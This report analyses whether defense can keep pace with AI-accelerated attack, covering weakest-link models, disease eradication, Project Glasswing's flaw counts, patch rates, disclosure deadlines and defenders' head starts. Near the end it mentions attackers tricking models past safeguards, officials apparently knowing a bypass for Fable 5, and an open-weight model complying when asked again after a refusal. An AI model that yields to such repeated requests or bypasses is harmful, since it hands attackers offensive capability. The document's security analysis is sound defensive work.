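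The rule determines when the deployment lag, L, ends. Suppose 50 operators need two years on average to install a new protection, and each operator that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing every month. If protecting two thirds of them is enough, L is about 2.2 years. If all of them have to finish, L is about nine years on average, because at least one is nearly always very late. If AI made installation ten times faster for every operator except the slowest, L would still be about nine years.

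AI probably saves the most time at the stage that needs only one success, and the least in deployments that need everyone to take part. This supports the view that fast invention favors attackers, but only for defenses that fail if even one participant is left unprotected.

### Why one success can be enough for attackers

An attack is a best-shot task for the attackers, meaning that only one of them has to succeed. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 attackers, it is over 99.99 percent. A hundred research teams looking for a defense would also have about a 63 percent chance of finding it if each had an independent 1 percent chance.

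For deployment, by contrast, adding operators makes it less likely that all of them are protected. If 50 operators are each independently 98 percent likely to have working protection, the chance that all 50 have it is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require each operator to be about 99.8 percent reliable. With 500 operators at 98 percent, the chance that none has a gap is about 1 in 24,000.

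These figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016), which covers missile defense, calculations of this kind require every trial to have the same chance of success and no outcome to affect another. Real operators often buy the same product. If it has a 98 percent chance of working for all 50 and otherwise fails for all of them, the chance of full protection is 98 percent instead of 36. The average number of unprotected operators is one in both cases, but a shared failure leaves all 50 exposed at once. Attackers can also share a method. If all 100 use one that works either for all of them or for none, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only 1 percent.

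A gap also does no harm until somebody finds it. If one operator in 50 is unprotected, an attacker who picks a target at random has a 2 percent chance of hitting it, and the chance that at least one of 100 such attackers hits it is 87 percent. An attacker who can easily scan all 50 will find the gap nearly every time. AI that makes scanning easier therefore brings real networks closer to the weakest-link case.

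Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a contest in which only the strongest attacker's effort counts for the attackers (best-shot) and only the weakest defender's effort counts for the defenders (weakest-link). Each side's chance of winning is its share of these two efforts. In the outcome that no group of players would want to leave together, only one attacker makes any effort, and every defender makes the same effort. If winning is worth $100 to each person, the active attacker and each defender spend $25, and the two sides are equally likely to win. With fifty defenders, the defense spends $1,250 in total against the attacker's $25.

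The defenders also have 50 times as much to lose as any one person, so the spending may still be worthwhile. But the model is too optimistic about defense in one way. Its attackers share a single prize, so they free-ride on each other and only one is active. Criminals who each want their own ransom have no reason to hold back when someone else attacks.

Defenders also don't know where the attack will come. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models a contest in which the side that commits more force to a target always wins it. If losing one target brings down the network, the attacker does best to strike a single target at random, so the defender can't tell which one to reinforce. In an experiment the paper describes, people playing the attacker did this more than 80 percent of the time. The attacker's task is much harder if any one target can keep the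 network going, because the attacker then has to defeat them all.

### The last country with a disease

Eradication is one of the clearest weakest-link problems, because a disease survives worldwide as long as it survives in one country. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* explains why the last country may not eliminate it. Suppose eliminating the disease would cost that country $100 million and save it $60 million, but save other countries $5 billion. The country would lose money by acting alone. Its own benefit also shrinks as its neighbors succeed, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. The other countries would gain greatly by paying, but each would prefer that another country paid.

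Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and Barrett estimated that the benefits were about 90 times the costs. Still, the World Health Organization approved the initial budget by only two votes, and for the first seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) used a global benefit-cost estimate of more than 400 to 1 and again found the weak financing surprising, because in theory countries should have had enough reason to help those that could not eliminate the disease themselves.

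Wild polio survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Pakistan had recorded five cases in 2026 by 7 October, compared with 31 in 2025, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio This Week* (2026). Afghanistan had recorded 42 by late October, up from 21 in all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. The program's strategy committee calls ending transmission in these two countries the most cost-efficient way to protect every country from wild polio, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026). But the program faced a 30 percent budget cut in 2026 and a $1.7 billion shortfall up to 2029, according to Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say,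 as funding cut by 30%*.

A country that vaccinates nearly all its children can stay free of polio even if the virus persists elsewhere, but it has to keep vaccinating each new generation. A single infected country can therefore keep every other country from stopping vaccination, but it has much less effect on whether a well-vaccinated country is safe.

### When partial coverage is enough

Vaccination can protect a population without reaching everyone. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects (1 − p) × R0 others. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below one, which gives the herd immunity threshold:

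threshold = 1 − 1/R0

If each case infects three others (an R0 of 3), the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67 percent. For polio, with an R0 of about 6, it is 83 percent. Barrett puts the R0 of measles at more than twice that of polio, so its threshold is about 92 percent or higher.

Coverage below the herd immunity threshold still helps. In the standard model of an epidemic, a disease with an R0 of 3 eventually infects about 94 percent of a population with no immunity. If half the population is immune beforehand, it infects about 29 percent of everyone, and if 60 percent are immune, about 13 percent. Each additional immune person reduces the total harm, whereas a dike does nothing until the last stretch is finished.

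This can shorten the exposure window. In the earlier vaccine example, deployment took ten years. If it takes that long to immunize everybody and coverage rises steadily, coverage passes 67 percent after 6.7 years. With research ten times faster, the window would then be 4.9 years instead of 8.2.

Herd immunity is harder to achieve in practice. If a vaccine works for only 80 percent of the people who get it, 83 percent of the population needs it to reach a threshold of 67 percent immunity. For a disease with an R0 of 6, even vaccinating everyone would not reach the threshold. People also don't mix evenly. A country with 80 percent immunity overall may have a city with only 50 percent, where each case of a disease with an R0 of 3 would infect 1.5 others. The outbreak could spread through that city, though it would tend to die out elsewhere.

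Vaccination also invites free riding. As coverage approaches the threshold, an unvaccinated person's risk falls toward zero, so even a small cost or side effect becomes a reason to skip the injection. In Barrett's model of an isolated country, if vaccination costs a tenth as much as infection and R0 is 3, voluntary vaccination stops at about 63 percent. It stops short of the threshold whenever vaccination has any cost, so governments have to make up the difference.

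Masks largely avoid this difficulty because the wearer gets much of the benefit. A nurse with a well-fitting respirator breathes in fewer pathogens even if nobody else on the ward has one. Somebody still has to make, distribute and wear the masks, but the first ones can protect people before the rest are made.

### What it costs to change the rule

Some weakest-link problems exist only because of how people arranged the defense. Brooks noticed that a landowner on Anarchia can build a dike around his own land, including the side that faces his neighbor. On a square island split between two owners, each normally builds the equivalent of two sides. An owner who wants separate protection builds three, which raises the total from four sides to five if the neighbor also builds along the coast. The extra 25 percent of dike keeps a careless neighbor from flooding him.

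Brooks criticizes other standard examples in the same way. Wartime convoys didn't have to travel at the speed of their slowest ship, because they left stragglers behind, and the liner *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because she was fast enough to avoid submarines. In the First World War, an enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole line collapsing. Brooks makes a good case that writers apply the weakest-link label too freely, but his examples don't weaken Barrett's point about eradication.

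A few internal dikes remove most of the danger, but separating everyone is much more expensive. Suppose the island is ten kilometers square, with an outer dike 40 kilometers long. Two internal dikes that divide the island into quarters add 20 kilometers, increasing the total length by half, and a single breach then floods only a quarter of the land. Dividing the island into 100 equal plots would limit a flood to 1 percent of the land, but would take 220 kilometers of dike, five and a half times the original length.

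The same design can help computer networks. The 50 operators in the earlier example are each 98 percent likely to have protection. Assuming attackers find every gap, the expected loss is 64 percent of the service if one breach brings down the whole network. It falls to 2 percent if the operators separate their networks so that each breach stays where it starts. The problem is then additive, because the total damage is the sum of the damage at each operator.

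Operators connect their networks to share spare capacity, monitor distant machines and let one engineer look after many sites. Besides new equipment, separate operators need more staff and larger reserves, and they can't help each other as easily when something breaks. Separation also does little against a flaw that all 50 share, so they would need different software as well, which is more work to maintain.

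Backups can also make people less careful. Two inspectors who each independently catch 90 percent of faults catch 99 percent together. If each relies on the other and catches only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that this kind of free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Automatic backups should have less of this problem because they work the same way whether or not there are others.

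Some weakest links are hard to fix directly. A DNA supplier can't contain the risk from a competitor that doesn't screen its orders. Society can add a defense elsewhere, such as equipment that cleans indoor air, which helps protect each building where it is installed even if some suppliers don't screen. This equipment costs far more than screening because there are millions of buildings and far fewer suppliers.

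These alternatives have deployment lags too, so operators may have to start separating their networks before anybody knows what the attack will be.

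## Can software flaws be fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Separating networks limits the damage from an unfixed flaw, but fixing the flaw is a more direct defense. AI has recently made the first step, finding flaws, much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early use of its model Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Within weeks they had found more than people could check, report and repair.

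### From discovery to installation

When an AI model flags a possible memory error in a free program that thousands of companies use, somebody has to confirm that the error is real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out a procedure for open-source software in which a researcher, usually at an outside security firm, reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the program's maintainers. The maintainers design a patch and release a new version. Every company that uses the program then has to test and install the new version.

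Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes it after an agreed period, often 90 days. The delay gives maintainers time to write a patch before attackers hear of the flaw, and the deadline discourages maintainers from leaving the flaw unpatched indefinitely.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than any other step. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*. That is roughly a fiftyfold increase if "several" and "a few" mean about the same number. AI also helps to write patches. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to send maintainers a draft patch with each report when it can produce one.

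People still have to decide whether a flaw is real and whether a patch breaks something else. Installing the patch depends on each user's staff and equipment, and there is little evidence so far that AI has made installation much faster.

### What Project Glasswing found

About 50 partners took part in the first weeks, most of which build or maintain software that much of the internet relies on. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

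Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published fuller figures for those. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often overrated its severity. If the rest of the 6,202 are confirmed at the same rate, the search found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

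Repairs were far behind discovery. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched and so leaves out the slowest repairs.

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs have shut some programs that pay outsiders to find flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

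Companies that own their code fixed flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies repairing their own software, while most open-source patches have to wait for volunteers. But it did not publish how many flaws the tool found, so outsiders can't calculate what share the companies fixed.

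Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported in open-source projects, at all levels of severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
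| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled in a little over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. There is also a backlog of flaws waiting to be reported. Outside reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others.

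The figures for the two dates are not strictly comparable. Anthropic cut three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The May total probably included some duplicates too, so the number of separate flaws reported may have grown by more than the table shows.

### How far to trust the counts

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data." He thought Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details others would need to check its claims. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

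Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, raised more specific doubts in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Anthropic said that 88 of the flaws had public advisories, but its ledger gave details of only 27. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Some patches predated Anthropic's reports, which suggests that maintainers or other researchers had found the same flaws first. Garrity calculated that at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates.

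The November dashboard addresses some of this. It lists many more published flaws, including a prominent one that Garrity had noticed was missing. It also gives a digital fingerprint for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Once the company publishes a finding, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made. Until then, outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word that the flaw is real and serious.

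Garrity's concern about the pace now looks better founded. At the average rate since May, reporting all the remaining candidates would take more than four years, though many will turn out to be false or duplicates. He was also right to wonder whether Anthropic would keep to its deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit.

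The count of patches is certainly too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the patch. The count of reports may be too high, because 3,225 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without outside review. Both errors would make repair look worse than it is. Even so, the true number of patches would have to be about four times the number Anthropic knows of for half of the reported flaws to have patches.

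Many of the reports are also recent. But maintainers had known about 1,596 of the flaws, those reported by 22 May, for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, maintainers would have patched 39 percent of them, or 49 percent if a fifth of the early reports were false or duplicates. Maintainers must have patched some later reports too, so the real share for the early ones is probably well below half, unless Anthropic has missed many patches.

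### Why a patch also helps attackers

A published patch shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Skilled people have done this for decades, but it took them time, and users could install the patch in the meantime. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes the comparison as the kind of mechanical analysis that AI models do very well. Silvanovich now assumes that attackers need no time between a patch and an attack, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model of how they behave.

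Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer, Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He could have done this well before the patch was public. Open-source maintainers usually discuss a flaw within a small group before they release the repair, so one leaked hint might now be enough for an attacker to find it. This is one developer's experience with one flaw, but attackers can repeat the experiment cheaply and as often as they like.

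The most widely quoted estimate of attackers' speed comes from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It puts the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

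These figures do not show that attackers now turn patches into attacks within hours. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws five days after each is patched, and a fourth 43 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, even though three of the four attacks came after a patch. The flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were all zero-days. Installing patches faster does not help before a patch exists, although it does stop attackers who join in later. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most of the fall since 2018 therefore needs an explanation other than AI, such as spies and criminals using more zero-days.

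Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until a flaw appears on the US government's list of known exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to five and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. A flaw joins this list only after somebody has noticed an attack, so the attacks started earlier. Rapid7, which sells security software, also confirmed that attackers had exploited only 0.8 percent of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1 percent in 2022. Defenders could safely ignore most flaws if they knew in advance which ones attackers would choose.

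### How quickly organizations install patches

The best data on how quickly organizations install fixes concern flaws on the same government list. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. The report also found that exploited flaws had become the most common way into an organization, accounting for 31 percent of breaches.

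Verizon's data end on 31 October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). That was months before Mythos Preview existed, so the AI models of 2026 cannot have caused the decline. The figures show how well organizations were coping before those models added to their work.

Organizations were falling behind because they had more flaws to fix, apparently not because they had slowed down. The median organization had 50 percent more flaws from the government's list than the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Abbasi, describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon, which count individual cases, such as one flaw on one machine. Once an organization detected a case, the median time to close it held steady at nine days, but the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. In 2025, 35 percent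 of cases were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent looked likely to stay open indefinitely.

Organizations eventually close about 91 percent of cases but fully fix only 26 percent of flaws, probably because under Verizon's stricter measure, a flaw is fully fixed only when every affected machine is patched. A company that patches 990 of its 1,000 computers has closed 99 percent of its cases but has not fully fixed the flaw.

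In 63.7 million cases in 2025, organizations patched a flaw before the government listed it. That was 30 percent more than in 2024, but such cases fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent of the total. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, concluded that telling people to patch faster no longer makes sense at these volumes, IT Brew's *By the numbers* reported. He would rather they reduce the number of systems attackers can reach. Abbasi would let software make repairs without waiting for people. Qualys has a commercial interest in that approach, but the records do suggest that current practice has reached a limit.

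### Are the flaws running out?

If software contains a limited number of flaws, defenders could fall behind for a few years and still win in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument for a long-run defensive advantage depends on the number being limited.

The most encouraging case is the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. This shows that a well-organized developer can repair a large batch quickly, but not how many flaws are left, because a better tool finds more of them even if the total is shrinking. A fall in discoveries from one version to the next, with equally thorough searches, would be stronger evidence that the total is shrinking.

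Research on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, gives no sign of such a fall, even though experts have studied the kernel for decades. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* summarizes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University. He and his students compared older GPT models with Mythos Preview, which had reportedly found 479 flaws in the kernel. The older models found about 300. When the team organized the models' work more like Anthropic's, they found about 600, and after the team trained them on features of past flaws, they found about 1,000. The team could no longer write reports and propose fixes as fast as it found flaws.

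Flaw counts across the industry are also rising. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 flaws in April 2026 and 118 in May, then 571 in June and 622 in July. By November VulnCheck had counted 100,000 newly discovered flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. But these counts depend on how hard people look, so they would rise for a while as people search more, even if software were getting safer.

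The overlap between separate searches could say more about how many flaws remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If two teams each find 300 flaws, the estimated total is 3,000 if they have 30 in common and 600 if they have 150 in common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives more frequent rediscovery of the same flaws as a reason for shortening its deadlines. This increase might mean the easily found flaws are running out. It might also mean similar models find similar flaws, in which case the formula underestimates the total.

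Whatever the cause, more overlap makes unrepaired flaws more dangerous, because attackers are more likely to find them too.

New code adds flaws too. In the WeLiveSecurity article, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET hopes that AI will eventually clear the backlog of flaws in old software while developers use it to check new programs before release, though he admits this may be misplaced optimism. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its maintainers remove 300 a year. If new code adds 100 a year, the flaws will be gone in five years, but if it adds 300, the total will never fall. Counts of discovered flaws don't show which case applies, because they combine flaws in last month's code with flaws that are 20 years old. The total also falls only when maintainers fix the flaws that are found, so the low rate of patching in open-source projects delays the time when flaws could run out.

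### Do defenders fix more than half in time?

In the extended zero-day model, growing effort on both sides eventually favors defenders only if more than half of the flaws they find are fixed before attackers can use them. A flaw counts toward this share, p, only if the patch is both written and installed in that time. No published figure measures p directly, but several measure part of it.

| Measure | Share | Main reasons it differs from p |
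|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws patched, May 2026 | 14% | Maintainers had known about most of them for only a few weeks |
| All reported open-source flaws patched, November 2026 | 12% | Anthropic misses some patches, and some reports are recent or false |
| Known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed, 2025 | 26% | One unpatched machine can count as a failure |
| Individual cases closed 28 days after listing, 2025 | 65% | Attackers were using the flaws before the government listed them |

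The first two figures miss some patches, but they could still be too high because they leave out installation. The last two leave out flaws that have no patch yet. They also concern flaws that attackers had already chosen, while an organization may have years to repair a flaw that no attacker has found.

If users install 65 percent of patches in time, p can exceed one half only if maintainers supply a patch in time for at least 77 percent of flaws, since 0.77 × 0.65 is about one half. If users install 90 percent in time, maintainers need to patch only 56 percent of flaws in time. The figures for open-source maintainers are far below either level, and they would have to be wrong by a large factor for p to exceed one half in open-source software today.

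The result is probably different for a product like Firefox, where one organization owns the code and can send updates to most users automatically. Both parts of p could then be high enough that finding more flaws with AI would make the product safer.

### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 two of the most active finders of flaws changed their disclosure rules. Google's Project Zero had given companies 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it before it published the details. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. It may give maintainers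 who are making progress two more weeks, and it aims for seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

The argument for shorter disclosure deadlines is that attackers may independently find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding it each month, keeping it private for three months carries a risk of about 3 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the three-month risk is about 49 percent, and a patch within one month would cut it to 20 percent. But a shorter deadline reduces the risk only if maintainers meet it. If they don't, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker who had not already found it.

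Companies that receive many of Project Zero's reports raised this objection to a sudden change. They also feared that a strict deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by others. Some developers might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that open-source maintainers would burn out and give up.

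These objections are strongest when the maintainers are volunteers. If a maintainer receives 20 reports and can finish one patch every two weeks, a 30-day deadline leaves 18 flaws unpatched when the details become public. A deadline can make a flaw a higher priority, but it doesn't add people to fix it. Anthropic tries to limit the problem by sending draft patches and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends large numbers of reports. The same deadline is much more reasonable for a large software company, which can hire more programmers.

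Google and Anthropic also disagree about what to do after a patch appears. Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Google's Project Zero has dropped its waiting period because attackers can learn almost everything from the patch, and it thinks the delay creates a false sense of secrecy. That reasoning fits attackers who have capable AI, but waiting may still slow down those who don't, so its value depends partly on who has access to the best models. Project Zero also ignores severity when it sets deadlines, because a serious flaw is no more likely to be discovered than a minor one. But a serious flaw does more harm once an attacker has it, which is a good reason to ask for faster repairs.

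### Automatic patching

If attackers can use a patch on the day it appears, publishing it sooner will not protect users who take 43 days to install it. Governments can order faster installation in some places. In July 2026, US federal agencies had three days to deal with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software after it was added to the list of exploited flaws, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Few hospitals or small firms could meet such a deadline by hand, so they would need automatic updates.

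The main risk of installing updates automatically is that an untested one breaks something, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did on a large scale. Suppose a company normally tests updates for 14 days, and each day of delay carries a 0.1 percent chance of a break-in, so skipping the tests avoids a 1.4 percent risk. If 1 percent of untested updates cause an outage, automatic installation is worthwhile whenever a break-in would cost more than about 70 percent as much as an outage. If AI raises the daily chance of a break-in tenfold, automatic installation is worthwhile unless an outage would cost more than about 14 times as much as a break-in. Companies can also lower the risk of an outage by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later.

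Defenders can protect some systems before a patch is ready. A comment on Schneier's September post lists proposals from Madhavapeddy that include developing security fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and having the companies that carry a website's traffic block attacks on a flaw until the site has updated. Blocking could protect thousands of sites at once, but only if the blocking rule doesn't reveal the flaw, and it doesn't help machines whose traffic doesn't pass through such a company. Equipment that has to run for months without a restart, including many industrial controllers, gains little from automatic patching, however quickly the patch arrives.

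## Do defenders get capable AI early enough?

If defenders get a powerful model before attackers have an equal one, they can search their software for flaws that few attackers could yet find, and fix them. In 2026 AI companies began giving their most capable models to selected defenders first to create this head start. How much it helps depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

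### The head start as a countdown

A head start begins when a defender gets to use a new AI capability and ends when attackers have an equal tool. If H is its length and L is again the deployment lag, here for a single defender, then:

exposure after attackers catch up = L − H

If defenders get a four-month head start, a company that can find, patch and update everything in two months finishes two months early, but a hospital that needs a year is exposed for eight months.

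Attackers can get AI as capable as the defenders' by training a model, stealing one, downloading an open-weight equivalent, or tricking a public model into ignoring its safeguards. Defenders' head start over each attacker lasts only until one of these methods works, so it may be much shorter against an intelligence agency than against a petty criminal.

A flaw that everyone has patched during the head start stays patched after attackers catch up. By then defenders may have a better model, but that helps only if they have used it. Attackers can exploit any unpatched flaw that their older model can find, however good the defenders' newest model is.

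### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner called this kind of period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Her argument starts from the fact that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching a given level of ability gets much cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a dangerous ability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million four years later.

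A government can watch the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model, but it would struggle to watch everyone able to spend $1 million. Toner compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She concludes that trying to permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading would be both invasive and ineffective. She would rather delay its spread a little and use the time to work on defenses.

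Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean anything that reduces harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. Adaptation to attacks on a power grid includes catching intruders early, patching software and giving hospitals backup power. They recommend staged release, in which a company gives a model to gradually larger groups, because it gives society more time to adapt. They also suggest using the best models for defense while widely available ones are still less capable.

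Toner's buffer starts earlier than a head start because it begins when people can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer, as do delays in releasing open models. Toner does not claim that the buffer will be enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She is also pessimistic about AI advancing so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, as they would under compression.

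### The releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Many of the Project Glasswing partners, which included Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, had already been using it for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement.

A second company, OpenAI, soon had a similar model, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones." The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. Ten attempts per model are too few to show which is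 better. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower," succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Both tests are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. The results show that two companies had models able to carry out long attacks without human help, but not that either model could get past a competent security team.

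On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need much stronger safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, 63 days after the restricted launch, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Safeguards passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Selected defenders got the same model as the public, under the name Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed.

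Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer. The order gave no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials apparently believed they knew a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Mythos 5 was available again by 21 August, this time to users of the company's scanning tool, Claude Security.

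OpenAI also restricted access. In September it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. Anthropic opened its program to many more verified defenders on 6 October. On 30 November it offered a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to verified security teams in the American public sector, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

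### When attackers catch up

Restrictions on a company's own model matter much less once anyone can download an equal one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, and got about as far through a simulated network as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates a gap of about four months across all abilities.

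AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if defenders have a lead of four to seven months, their models can reliably complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers' models can.

Open models were also cheap and easy to misuse. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but it usually complied when the testers asked again.

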